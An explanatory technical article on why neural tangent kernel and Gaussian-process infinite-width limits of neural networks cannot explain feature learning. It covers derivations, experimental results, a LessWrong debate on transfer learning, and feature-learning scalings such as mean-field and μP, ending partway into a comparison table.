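# Why neural tangent kernel and Gaussian-process limits cannot explain feature learning

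## The two infinite-width limits and the case for them

The Gaussian-process limit and the neural tangent kernel limit describe the behaviour that a neural network approaches as its width, the number of neurons in each hidden layer, grows without bound. Exact statements about a real network are hard to derive because it has millions or billions of parameters. At infinite width, much of the detail averages out, and short formulas describe what the network computes before training and how training changes it.

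In both limits the network becomes equivalent to a kernel method, an older and simpler kind of learning program that predicts by comparing a new case with stored examples. Around 2018 and 2019 this equivalence looked like a promising start on a theory of why neural networks work. The pseudonymous author interstice argued for this view on the online forum LessWrong in 2019, but two years later argued that the two limits cannot explain feature learning, in which training changes what hidden neurons compute so that they represent structure relevant to the task.

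### Networks, features and kernels

A neural network with one hidden layer takes a list of numbers $x$, say the brightness of each pixel in an image, and turns it into an output in two stages. Each hidden neuron $i$ multiplies the inputs by its own weights $w_i$, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result, $h_i(x)=\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$, is the neuron's activation. The output is a weighted sum of the activations:

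$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,h_i(x)$$

Here $n$ is the width and the $v_i$ are the output weights. The factor $1/\sqrt n$ keeps the sum from growing with the width. Most networks also add a constant to each sum, which changes nothing essential below. A deep network has several hidden layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as its input.

A feature is what a hidden neuron, or a layer of them, computes from an input. In a trained image network, one neuron might respond to vertical edges and another to patches of fur. Before training, neurons have no such roles because their weights are random, usually drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight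 increases, and each training step moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

A kernel is a function $K(x,x')$ that measures the similarity of two inputs. A kernel method for telling cats from dogs labels a new photograph by adding up contributions from the training photographs, each weighted by its similarity to the new one. The method learns only the size of each contribution. With squared error as the loss, this is a linear algebra problem, which is why mathematicians understand kernel methods much better than neural networks. An ordinary kernel method uses a kernel chosen in advance and keeps it fixed during training.

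### The Gaussian-process limit

At random initialization, the one-hidden-layer network's output on a single input $x$ is a sum of $n$ terms, $v_i h_i(x)/\sqrt n$. The terms are independent and identically distributed with mean zero. By the central limit theorem, their sum tends to a Gaussian as $n$ grows, whatever the distribution of a single activation, provided its variance is finite.

The same argument works for several inputs at once. The outputs on $x$ and $x'$ tend to a joint Gaussian distribution whose covariance is

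$$K(x,x')=\mathbb E\,[\,h(x)\,h(x')\,],$$

the product of one neuron's activations on the two inputs, averaged over the random weights. A random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process, and this is how Neal (1994) connected the two subjects. Choosing random weights for an infinitely wide network amounts to drawing a function from a Gaussian distribution over functions, and $K$ settles which distribution it is.

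$K$ can also be obtained from a single network. The average of $h_i(x)h_i(x')$ over the neurons in a layer is that layer's feature kernel, and by the law of large numbers it tends to $K$ as the width grows. Two infinitely wide networks with different random weights therefore have different neurons but assign the same similarity to every pair of inputs. For ReLU neurons with standard Gaussian weights and inputs of length one, this similarity is 0.5 for identical inputs, about 0.30 for inputs 60 degrees apart, about 0.16 for inputs at right angles and zero for opposite inputs. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams derived explicit kernels for some other nonlinear functions.

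Learning in this limit means Bayesian inference: start with the whole distribution over functions and condition on the training data. Because everything is Gaussian, the average prediction has a closed form. For training inputs $X$ with labels $y$ and no noise, it is

$$\bar f(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,y,$$

where $K(X,X)$ is the table of similarity scores among all the training inputs. Gradient descent gives essentially the same predictor if it trains only the output weights $v_i$ and leaves the hidden layer alone. So the features in this limit are random ones by construction.

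The proof is harder for networks with more than one hidden layer. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) takes the layers to infinite width one after another. Each layer then receives exactly Gaussian inputs from the layer below, so the central limit theorem applies again and each layer's kernel determines the next. But real networks do not have an infinitely wide layer feeding a finite one. If all the layers widen together, the inputs to the second layer are only approximately Gaussian at any finite width, and the errors could in principle accumulate. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proves that these errors do not accumulate, for any fixed number of layers and any nonlinearity that grows at most linearly. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (Yang, 2019) extends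 the result to a wide range of other architectures.

The limit also did well in experiments. Lee and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The best Gaussian process often beat fully connected networks trained in the usual way, and the trained networks approached the Gaussian process's accuracy as their width increased. Matthews and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with finite networks under careful Bayesian sampling and found close agreement on five of six small datasets. They also remarked that Gaussian-process behaviour might be undesirable, since it implies the lack of a hierarchical representation.

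### The neural tangent kernel

People usually train networks by running gradient descent on all the weights, rather than by Bayesian inference or by adjusting only the last layer. The second limit covers this case, and the idea behind it needs only first-order calculus.

Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights, and consider two inputs, $A$ and $B$. Suppose the network's output on $A$ should be $y_A$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error at $A$, with a small learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights by

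$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\big(f(A)-y_A\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(A).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(A)$ lists how much the output on $A$ responds to each weight. But $B$ passes through the same weights, so its output moves too. To first order the change is

$$\Delta f(B)=\nabla_\theta f(B)\cdot\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\big(f(A)-y_A\big)\;\nabla_\theta f(A)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(B).$$

The last factor, the inner product of the two output gradients, is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), $\Theta(A,B)$. If the outputs on $A$ and $B$ depend on the same weights in the same direction, correcting the output on $A$ also moves the output on $B$ the same way.

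Summing over all the training examples $x_j$ and letting the steps become very small gives the update rule for the output on any input:

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt}=-\sum_j \Theta(x,x_j)\,\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big).$$

This holds for a network of any width, but it is not much help on its own, because $\Theta$ depends on the weights, which start out random and change throughout training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the width goes to infinity, $\Theta$ at initialization tends to a deterministic function fixed by the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. They also proved that in this limit $\Theta$ stays constant during training.

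The one-hidden-layer network shows why the first half is true. Working out the gradients gives

$$\Theta(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_i h_i(x)h_i(x')+(x\cdot x')\,\frac1n\sum_i v_i^2\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x').$$

The first sum, which comes from training the output weights, is the feature kernel again. The second comes from training the hidden weights. Both are averages over $n$ neurons, so they converge to fixed values as $n$ grows. With ReLU neurons and inputs of length one, the total is 1 for identical inputs, about 0.47 for inputs 60 degrees apart and about 0.16 at 90 degrees. A step that raises the output on $A$ by 0.1 therefore raises the output on an input 60 degrees away by about 0.047. Training moves each weight so little that neither average shifts and the individual features barely change.

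Once $\Theta$ is constant, the update rule is a linear differential equation with a standard solution. The matrix $H$ holds the kernel values between training inputs. Its eigenvectors are patterns of error across the training set, and the error along a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. If every eigenvalue is positive, the training error goes to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that this condition holds when the training inputs are distinct and lie on a sphere and the nonlinearity is not a polynomial. Patterns with large eigenvalues disappear first, which gives a reason for the old practice of stopping training early, because the patterns still unlearned at that point are often mostly noise.

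If the network starts with outputs of zero, the fully trained predictor is

$$f_\infty(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,H^{-1}\,y.$$

This is the Gaussian-process formula with a different kernel in it. (A network that starts from nonzero outputs keeps an extra random term, which vanishes on the training examples.)

Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks for 200 steps and saw the kernel grow noticeably at width 500 but stay almost fixed at width 10,000. Their proof takes the layer widths to infinity one at a time and covers only a finite training time. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, removed both restrictions for ReLU networks whose outputs are scaled down to start near zero. They proved that a fully trained network of large but finite width makes nearly the same prediction as the kernel formula. But even for the kernel at initialization,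 their guarantee requires a width that grows as the sixth power of the depth and the inverse fourth power of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes sixteen times the width. The theorem does not cover narrower networks, though they may well behave the same way.

### The hopeful case in 2019

Interstice's 2019 post argued that theorists now had "an arguably complete understanding" of initialization and training dynamics in a certain infinite-width limit, contrary to the common view that nobody understands neural networks and that progress on them comes from trial and error. Within that limit, the claim is fair. Separate formulas give the distribution of functions before training, the path that training takes, and the function at the end. The convergence result was especially welcome because the loss of a neural network, plotted against its weights, has hills and valleys where gradient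 descent could apparently get stuck. In the kernel regime, where the output evolves by gradient descent with a fixed kernel, training always reaches zero training error if the kernel has positive eigenvalues.

These arguments would matter little if infinitely wide networks performed poorly. The post's main evidence that they perform well came from Arora and colleagues, who found an efficient way to compute the exact NTK of convolutional networks, which slide one small set of weights across an image. Their best kernel classified 77.43% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about ten points above the previous best for a method of this type. The finite network with the same eleven layers reached 82.92%. The post put the difference at 6 points and concluded that kernel-like behaviour may not account for all of the networks' good performance but seems to explain at least some of it.

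The full set of results is less uniform than that one pair of numbers. Arora and colleagues tested five depths, with and without global average pooling, a final step that averages each feature over all positions in the image:

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
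| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The kernels are more accurate than the networks at three layers. Without pooling, the kernels peak at six layers while the networks keep improving, and by 21 layers the kernel is more than 11 points behind. With pooling, the networks lead by between 5 and 7 points from four layers on. The networks were trained without data augmentation, batch normalization and the other usual aids, so the table compares kernels with stripped-down networks, not with the best image classifiers of the day. That was the right comparison for isolating the effect of width. Arora and colleagues concluded from the gap that theory confined to the NTK regime probably could not yet fully explain the success of neural networks. Kernels compared better with networks when data were scarce. In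 *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019), a convolutional NTK beat a standard 34-layer network on samples of up to 640 CIFAR-10 images but could lose at 1,280.

These numbers are now dated and matter mainly as the evidence behind the optimism. Interstice acknowledged that an NTK usually does worse than the network it comes from, and that kernel regression scales badly because the computation grows as the cube of the number of training examples. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so it would take roughly 17,000 times as much computation, and interstice knew of nobody who had tried it. The post also mentioned theoretical work suggesting that networks can solve some problems that no kernel method can.

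(A further part of the post surveyed attempts to prove bounds on a network's error on unseen data.)

Interstice did not think the theory was directly useful yet for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, but argued that it could be in the long run. If developers build very capable AI out of neural networks, it will matter a great deal which of the many functions that fit the training data a network learns. Knowing this could help people choose a class of models and monitor what a model has learned during training. Interstice thought the argument also applied to people who consider neural networks too insecure to build on. They would still need to know why the networks perform so well before they could put the same ingredients into something safer, and interstice doubted that pure thought would be enough, since so few AI techniques work well.

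This hope requires more from the theory than accuracy on CIFAR-10. Monitoring what a network has learned requires an account of what its hidden neurons represent, but the NTK results are about outputs.

### What kernel theory still explains

Kernel theory did not go away when its limits became clear. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey whose authors include Arthur Jacot of the original NTK paper, still count it among the solvable cases that a full theory should build on. They present it through linearized networks. Near its initial weights $\theta_0$, a network is approximately

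$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

which is a straight-line function of the weights, though still a complicated function of the input. Training this approximation on squared error is kernel regression with the NTK.

The theory accurately predicts a linearized network's error on new data from the kernel's eigenvalues and how the target function decomposes into the kernel's eigenfunctions. The network needs fewer examples when more of the target lies in eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. Since the architecture determines the kernel, one can trace a linearized network's preference for some functions over others to its design. Applied to realistic data, the same analysis accounts for a tendency to learn simple functions that generalize.

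Linearized models also show double descent, so feature learning is evidently not necessary for it. In double descent, a model's error on new data can rise to a peak as the model grows, near the size at which it can just fit the training set, and then fall again. This contradicts the old expectation that larger models overfit more. Linearized models also reproduce some scaling laws, in which error falls as a power of the amount of data or the size of the model.

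In the same survey, Simon and colleagues also write that linearized networks miss the strong feature learning of ordinary ones, and that predictions based on them often overstate how much data a network needs. Linearization also removes the difficult part of optimization, because a linearized network's squared-error loss has no bad local minima.

The neural tangent kernel may be closer to practice when applied to fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on a narrower task. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning takes place in a nearly linear regime. The kernel in this case comes from the gradients of a pretrained network, so the linear account takes the features shaped by pretraining as given.

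## Why features stay fixed in these limits

In the 2021 post, interstice argues that hidden neurons cannot learn to represent features such as curves, elements of grammar or cats in either limit. In the NTK limit, training changes the network's output but not the functions its hidden neurons compute. So if a trained network contains a "car detector", that neuron must already have detected cars at random initialization, which is extremely unlikely for a function of any complexity. Interstice took the argument from *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020), which proves it for networks of any depth.

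The claim sounds contradictory. The network computes its output from the hidden neurons, so it is hard to see how it could learn to fit its training data if none of them changes.

### How the output moves without the features

The one-hidden-layer network from the previous section, $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i v_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$, is enough to show what happens. The weights $v_i$ and $w_i$ start at sizes that do not depend on the width $n$. Take one gradient step on a single training example $x_0$ with label $y$, and write $r=f(x_0)-y$ for the error. With squared error as the loss, the hidden weights of neuron $i$ move by

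$$\Delta w_i=-\frac{\eta\, r}{\sqrt n}\;v_i\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x_0)\,x_0 .$$

Neuron $i$ affects the output only through the factor $v_i/\sqrt n$, so the gradient that reaches its weights carries the same factor. Nothing else in the expression depends on the width. The neuron's activation on any other input $x$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta h_i(x)\approx-\frac{\eta\, r}{\sqrt n}\;v_i\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x_0)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,(x_0\cdot x),$$

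which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The activation itself is of order 1, so in a very wide network the change is negligible.

To get the effect on the output, multiply each change by $v_i/\sqrt n$ and add up:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i v_i\,\Delta h_i(x)\approx-\eta\, r\,(x_0\cdot x)\;\frac1n\sum_i v_i^2\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x_0)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x).$$

The $v_i$ now appears squared because each neuron's movement is proportional to its own output weight. The $n$ small contributions therefore add up instead of cancelling, and their sum is of order 1. This sum is the second term of the NTK formula in the previous section. The output weights also move by order $1/\sqrt n$, which gives the first term. Both layers therefore train in the NTK limit, and the hidden layer's share of the change in the output does not shrink with width.

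In a footnote to their post, interstice says that each neuron's change only has to be of order $1/N$, where $N$ is the width, and not $1/\sqrt N$. The $1/\sqrt N$ figure is the change in a neuron's activation. The output formula multiplies that change by another $1/\sqrt N$, so the neuron's contribution to the output changes by order $1/N$.

A small example puts numbers on this. Drop the nonlinearity and let the only input be 1, so that

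$$f=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i v_i u_i$$

and each $u_i$ is a feature. Suppose that the $u_i$ and the $v_i$ both have an average square of 1, that the output starts at 0 and should be 1, that the loss is $(f-1)^2/2$, and that the learning rate is 0.25. The first step adds $0.25\,v_i/\sqrt n$ to each $u_i$ and $0.25\,u_i/\sqrt n$ to each $v_i$. The new output is

$$f_{\text{new}}=0.25\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\left(u_i^2+v_i^2\right)=0.5,$$

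half of it from each layer. (One further term is proportional to the starting output, which is zero.) Meanwhile the average squared feature goes from 1 to $1+0.0625/n$. At a width of 10,000, the output has covered half the distance to its target, a typical feature has moved by 0.0025, and the average squared feature has moved by about 0.000006.

That average is the feature kernel of this small network. Yang and Hu show that, in the NTK limit, the feature kernel keeps its initial value after any number of training steps that does not grow with the width. This is a case of a more general theorem about how networks scale, which the next section covers.

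### Training to convergence, and combinations of neurons

In a comment under the post, johnswentworth objected that a single gradient step is the wrong test because it does not fit the training data. Features might move much further by the time training converges.

Interstice replied that the result holds for arbitrarily many steps and cited the original NTK paper by Jacot and colleagues, whose argument johnswentworth then accepted. Their theorem covers a whole period of training if the total error signal over that period stays bounded as the width grows, and they verify this condition for squared error. In the small example, too, the features move little over many steps. The error halves at every step, so all the later steps together move the features about as far as the first step did. When the output reaches 1, a typical feature at width 10,000 has moved by 0.005, and the average squared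 feature by about 0.00004.

Johnswentworth then asked whether individual neurons are the right thing to examine. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks often work with linear combinations of activations, for instance with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most across inputs. A combination of many neurons could change a lot even if no single neuron did.

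Interstice first answered that adding up neurons does not help. If one adds $\sqrt n$ activations, their changes might sum to order 1, but the original activations sum to order $n^{1/4}$, which is much larger. Johnswentworth pointed out that this estimate assumes a random combination, whereas PCA might pick out the combinations that training changed. Interstice partly conceded, agreeing that some combinations do change by order 1, such as the one that weights each neuron by its effect on the output at some input. Jacot and colleagues similarly remark that individual activations barely vary but their collective variation is significant, and that this is how the lower layers learn.

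A combination of activations can change without changing the leading components found by PCA. In the example, the combination that changes most is the one along $v$, which is the network's output. The list of activations moves by 0.25 in that direction, but its total length is $\sqrt n$, which is 100 at width 10,000. PCA on a set of inputs depends only on the inner products between their activation lists, which equal the feature kernel multiplied by $n$. If the feature kernel does not change, neither do the leading components.

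More generally, johnswentworth suspected that when a proof seems to contradict what people see in practice, someone has usually misread what it proves, and so wanted somebody to run an experiment that examined the inside of an NTK model. This is awkward because people who "take the NTK limit" usually compute the kernel from a formula and never build a network. A plot in Yang and Hu comes fairly close to such an experiment. They ran PCA on the representations of US cities and states that different networks had learned from text, and the NTK model's representations looked essentially random.

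### Sampling networks instead of training them

The Gaussian-process limit needs its own argument. When only the output weights train, the features are random by construction, as the previous section explained. But the same limit also describes drawing whole networks at random and keeping the ones that fit the data. This procedure does not fix the hidden layers, so the networks it keeps could in principle have unusual hidden layers.

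Commenters disputed this possibility in a thread on work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who had argued that stochastic gradient descent (the usual form of gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time) behaves much like picking a random network from among those that perform equally well. Interstice doubted that the result would extend to complex tasks, partly because random sampling at infinite width is the same as Gaussian-process regression and so should not learn features. A defender replied that the Gaussian process description discards all information about the weights in each layer. On this view, the sampled networks might still learn features, even though a kernel formula cannot show it.

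One paper derives the distribution of the weights in each layer after conditioning on the data. At infinite width, conditioning changes this distribution only in the last layer.

If we fix the hidden weights and average over the output weights, the network's outputs on the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is that network's feature kernel. By Bayes' rule, the data can then change the relative probability of two sets of hidden weights only if their feature kernels differ. At infinite width, practically every random draw of the hidden weights gives the same feature kernel, so conditioning on the data leaves their distribution unchanged. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) includes this result as a special case, in which the limiting kernel is deterministic. The paper also covers less common ways of drawing the initial weights, for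 which the kernel stays random even at infinite width and conditioning can make some kernels more probable relative to others.

For small networks, the posterior can be sampled directly. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020) draws networks at random and accepts each with a probability that depends on how well it fits the data. As the width grows, the mean and covariance of the accepted networks' outputs approach those of the Gaussian process. This result concerns only the outputs, not the features in the hidden layers.

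The defender had a better case for narrow networks. If a network is barely large enough to represent the right function, its early layers must end up far from a typical random draw. The argument from Bayes' rule does not apply to narrow networks, because their feature kernels vary a good deal from one draw to the next. Interstice held that randomly sampled networks can learn features only because of their finite size, whereas gradient descent can also learn features at infinite width if the network is scaled differently.

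### What transfers to a new task

Interstice's practical argument concerned transfer learning, which means training a network on one task and reusing it on another, usually with less data. A common version keeps the hidden layers fixed and fits a new output layer to the new task. This is linear regression on the old network's features, and its predictions depend on those features only through the feature kernel. In the NTK limit, pretraining leaves the feature kernel unchanged, so even after pretraining on a million images, the predictions on the new task are exactly those that random weights would have given.

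Yang and Hu prove that if the output layer is replaced for a new task, pretraining in the NTK limit is no better than random initialization, even when the whole network is fine-tuned. The same holds if a new deep network replaces the output layer.

The theorem does not automatically cover cases where the old output layer stays. Suppose pretraining produced the function $f_{\text{old}}$, and training now continues on new inputs $X$ with labels $y$. In the NTK limit with squared error, the result is

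$$f(x)=f_{\text{old}}(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,H^{-1}\,\big(y-f_{\text{old}}(X)\big).$$

The kernel $\Theta$ is still the one from random initialization, and $H$ is the matrix of its values on the new inputs. Pretraining affects the result only through $f_{\text{old}}$, the function that the second round of training starts from.

Johnswentworth argued that this could be useful, because a better starting point can speed up convergence and, when many functions fit the new data equally well, influences which one training finds. Interstice agreed that it had been careless to say the NTK cannot do transfer learning at all, and said instead that it does "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible".

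The formula shows why so little transfers. Starting from $f_{\text{old}}$ helps if it is already close to the right answer on the new task, but not if the two tasks merely depend on the same features. In Interstice's example, two tasks both involve recognizing eyes, but the NTK transfers something useful only if eyes are related to the correct output in the same way in both. An extreme case is a new task that is the old one with its sign flipped. A person, or a network with good features, would learn it easily. In the NTK limit, the correction term is close to zero for an input that resembles none of the new training examples. The network still predicts the old answer there, and its squared error is four times what it would have been from a starting output of zero.

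Interstice doubted that such weak transfer could explain the success of transfer learning in practice, but admitted having no empirical proof. Johnswentworth thought the evidence favoured the NTK as an account of how networks perform on their original task. If so, transfer would have to work for an entirely different reason, which johnswentworth found less plausible than that people had misread the theorem. This argument depends on how well kernels match networks on harder tasks, and a later section covers that evidence.

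### Detectors that exist before training

Another commenter questioned whether a big random network is really so unlikely to contain a car detector. The commenter had in mind *Multi-Prize Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Diffenderfer and Kailkhura, 2021), which reports finding accurate networks inside random ones. Diffenderfer and Kailkhura started from a randomly weighted network, removed most of its connections, and kept only the sign of each remaining weight, with one common scale per layer. They never trained the remaining weights. On CIFAR-10, such a subnetwork classified 94.8% of test images correctly, compared with 93.02% for a conventionally trained network of the same design. They also proved that a wide enough random network contains, with high probability, a subnetwork that approximates any given target network.

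This undercuts the bare claim that useful functions are unlikely to exist at initialization. A network with 100 connections already has about $10^{30}$ ways to choose which ones to keep, and real networks have millions of connections.

But an algorithm has to find the right subnetwork. Diffenderfer and Kailkhura's gives every connection a score, adjusts the scores by gradient descent on the training loss, and removes the connections with the lowest scores. This is a form of training, because it uses the labelled examples to decide which inputs each hidden neuron keeps, and a neuron that loses most of its inputs computes a different function. Neither limit includes this kind of search. In the NTK limit, the similarity of two images is an average over all the neurons, so a single car detector among 10,000 neurons has a weight of 1/10,000 in the feature kernel, and training on pictures of cars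 does not raise it. The commenter also suggested that very slight tweaks might turn some random neurons into detectors. The NTK limit allows changes of order $1/\sqrt n$, but these leave each neuron computing practically the same function as before.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained language model

Kernel methods seem to do well at transfer in one setting, fine-tuning. Simon and colleagues cite two papers to support their statement that fine-tuning is nearly linear, but one supports it more strongly than the other.

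The more direct evidence comes from *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022). The paper computes the tangent kernel of RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words, at its pretrained weights. It compares kernel regression with ordinary fine-tuning on 14 classification tasks, mostly with 16 or 64 labelled examples per class. The kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the tasks. On one sentiment task with 16 examples per class, it scored 88.3%, against 89.0% for fine-tuning.

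Good accuracy alone does not show that fine-tuning follows the kernel, so Malladi and colleagues also checked the training itself. They tested whether the linearized model recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stays roughly the same from start to finish. Eight of the 14 tasks passed consistently. Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, and half the improvement is a fairly lenient standard for calling fine-tuning linear.

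The phrasing of the task mattered a great deal. For a film review, a prompt such as "It was" followed by a blank turns classification into the fill-in-the-blank problem that the model already knows, with "great" and "terrible" as the possible answers. On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 points with a prompt, it trailed by as much as 16 without one. On a question-classification task whose prompt was just a colon, the kernel scored 56.0% and fine-tuning scored 80.3%. Their theoretical explanation is that when the pretrained model can nearly do the task already, its errors are small, so the weights move little and the linear approximation stays accurate.

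Ren and Sutherland (2024) write in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that a fixed kernel "might be too strong" an assumption for fine-tuning large language models. Their analysis requires only that the relative influence of one training example on different predictions stay fairly stable. When they trained a network on handwritten digits, the kernel's magnitude kept changing considerably, but the ranking of which digits influenced each other most held steady. Computing the kernel of a large language model would have taken too much computation, so they tracked an indirect measure, which was also relatively stable. These results support their weaker assumption, which does not require training to be linear.

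In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) note that fine-tuning is not always linear, but that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights can make it more nearly linear. They prove a bound on the resulting gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. Too strong a penalty can hurt performance on the new task by keeping the model from adapting enough.

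Even where fine-tuning is close to linear, its kernel comes from pretrained weights, whereas the kernel in the infinite-width theory comes from random ones. Gradients at random weights reflect only the architecture, while gradients at RoBERTa's pretrained weights also reflect what the model has learned about English. Interstice noticed the same difference in a study by Maddox and colleagues, which johnswentworth had found and which seemed to show transfer learning with the NTK. Maddox and colleagues had trained the network in the ordinary way before computing the kernel.

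If pretraining had taken place in the NTK limit, the pretrained kernel would be identical to the kernel computed at random weights, and the two would perform equally well on film reviews. But a kernel with no information about English seems unlikely to reach 88% from 32 labelled examples. The pretrained kernel's success is therefore evidence that the kernel changed during pretraining, which the NTK limit rules out.

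## Infinite-width limits in which features change

Features freeze in the NTK limit because the output sum is multiplied by $1/\sqrt n$ and the learning rate does not depend on the width $n$. Other scalings lead to infinite-width limits in which features change during training. Four groups published the first such limit, called the mean-field limit, in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer: Sirignano and Spiliopoulos; Chizat and Bach; Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden.

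### The mean-field limit

The mean-field limit divides the output by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$:

$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,h_i(x).$$

Each weight now has a gradient of order $1/n$, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to $n$ for the weights to move in the infinite-width limit.

We can change the output of the small linear network from the previous section to $f=\frac1n\sum_i v_iu_i$ and its learning rate to $0.25n$, keeping the same input, target and initial weights. The first step then adds $0.25\,v_i$ to each feature $u_i$ and $0.25\,u_i$ to each $v_i$, whatever the width. As before, the output rises by 0.25 times the average of $u_i^2+v_i^2$, from 0 to 0.5. But the average squared feature rises from 1 to $1+0.25^2=1.0625$ at any large width, whereas in the NTK version it rose by $0.0625/n$.

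The changed features also affect the rest of training. The average of $u_i^2+v_i^2$, which determines how fast the output changes, has grown from 2 to 2.125. The second step therefore brings the output to 0.77, compared with 0.75 in the NTK version. By the time the output reaches 1, the average squared feature is about 1.36, whereas it ended at 1.00004 in the NTK version at width 10,000.

Features cannot move this far under the $1/\sqrt n$ scaling, because the output would diverge as $n$ grows. At the start, the products $v_iu_i$ have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is of order $\sqrt n$. A gradient step moves each $u_i$ in the direction of its own $v_i$. If the step adds $0.25\,v_i$ to each $u_i$, each product gains $0.25\,v_i^2$, which is positive, so the sum grows by order $n$. Dividing this sum by $\sqrt n$ would leave an output of order $\sqrt n$, whereas dividing by $n$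 keeps the output finite.

The drawback of these limits is that the network starts as the zero function instead of a random draw from a Gaussian process. Yang and Hu prove that this happens in every feature-learning limit of the family they study, and that the function stays deterministic throughout training. So these limits have no counterpart to Bayesian inference with a Gaussian process. In Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning*, Yoshua Bengio points out that differences between random initializations can therefore no longer indicate how uncertain the model is.

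### Feature learning or a fixed kernel

Yang and Hu place the NTK and mean-field scalings in one family. Each layer $l$ has weights $W^l=n^{-a_l}w^l$, where the entries of $w^l$ are trainable parameters with initial variance $n^{-2b_l}$. The learning rate is $\eta\,n^{-c}$ for some constant $\eta$. A parametrization is a choice of the exponents $a_l$, $b_l$ and $c$. In the small example, the NTK version has $a_2=\tfrac12$ and the mean-field version has $a_2=1$ and $c=-1$, with all other exponents zero.

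Some choices are useless. In an unstable parametrization, activations or outputs grow without bound as the width increases. In a trivial one, the output never changes. Yang and Hu classify the rest by an exponent $r$, defined so that training changes the activations in the last hidden layer by order $n^{-r}$. In the small example,

$$r=a_2+b_2+c.$$

The first two terms give the size of the output weight through which the gradient reaches a neuron, and the third gives the learning rate. The formula yields $r=\tfrac12$ for the NTK version and $r=0$ for the mean-field version. The general formula also includes the exponents of the other layers and accounts for cases where training makes the output weights much larger than they were initially.

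Their dichotomy theorem states that every stable, nontrivial parametrization in the family has a limit that either learns features ($r=0$) or is in the kernel regime ($r>0$), but never both. No parametrization in the family has an intermediate limit, such as the NTK update rule with a second-order correction.

Yang and Hu also prove that the features change if and only if the feature kernel does. This rules out the possibility that the features only rotate together, which would leave every similarity between inputs unchanged and give a new output layer no benefit.

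The theorem applies to fully connected networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with a tanh or smoothed ReLU nonlinearity. Yang and Hu expect it to hold for other nonlinearities, but not all, because a linear network that trains only its first layer changes its features and still follows a fixed kernel. The number of training steps must also stay fixed as the width grows. Lewkowycz and colleagues studied a simple model in which a large learning rate takes a network out of the kernel regime, but only after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the width.

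"Feature learning" also has a weak meaning in the theorem, requiring only that activations change by an amount that does not vanish with width, for at least one choice of training data and learning rate. This does not guarantee that the new features are useful, which has to be tested experimentally.

### Maximal update parametrization

The mean-field scaling does not extend easily to deep networks. The obvious extension puts a factor of $1/n$ in every layer after the first. Each neuron in the second hidden layer then averages $n$ terms with random signs, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that both the features and the gradients degenerate to zero in networks with more than four layers.

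Yang and Hu propose the maximal update parametrization (μP), which scales each kind of layer differently. Chen and colleagues list the scalings for stochastic gradient descent. Each cell below gives the variance of the initial weights and then the learning rate, up to constants, with all multipliers absorbed into the weights:

| Layer | Standard | NTK | μP |
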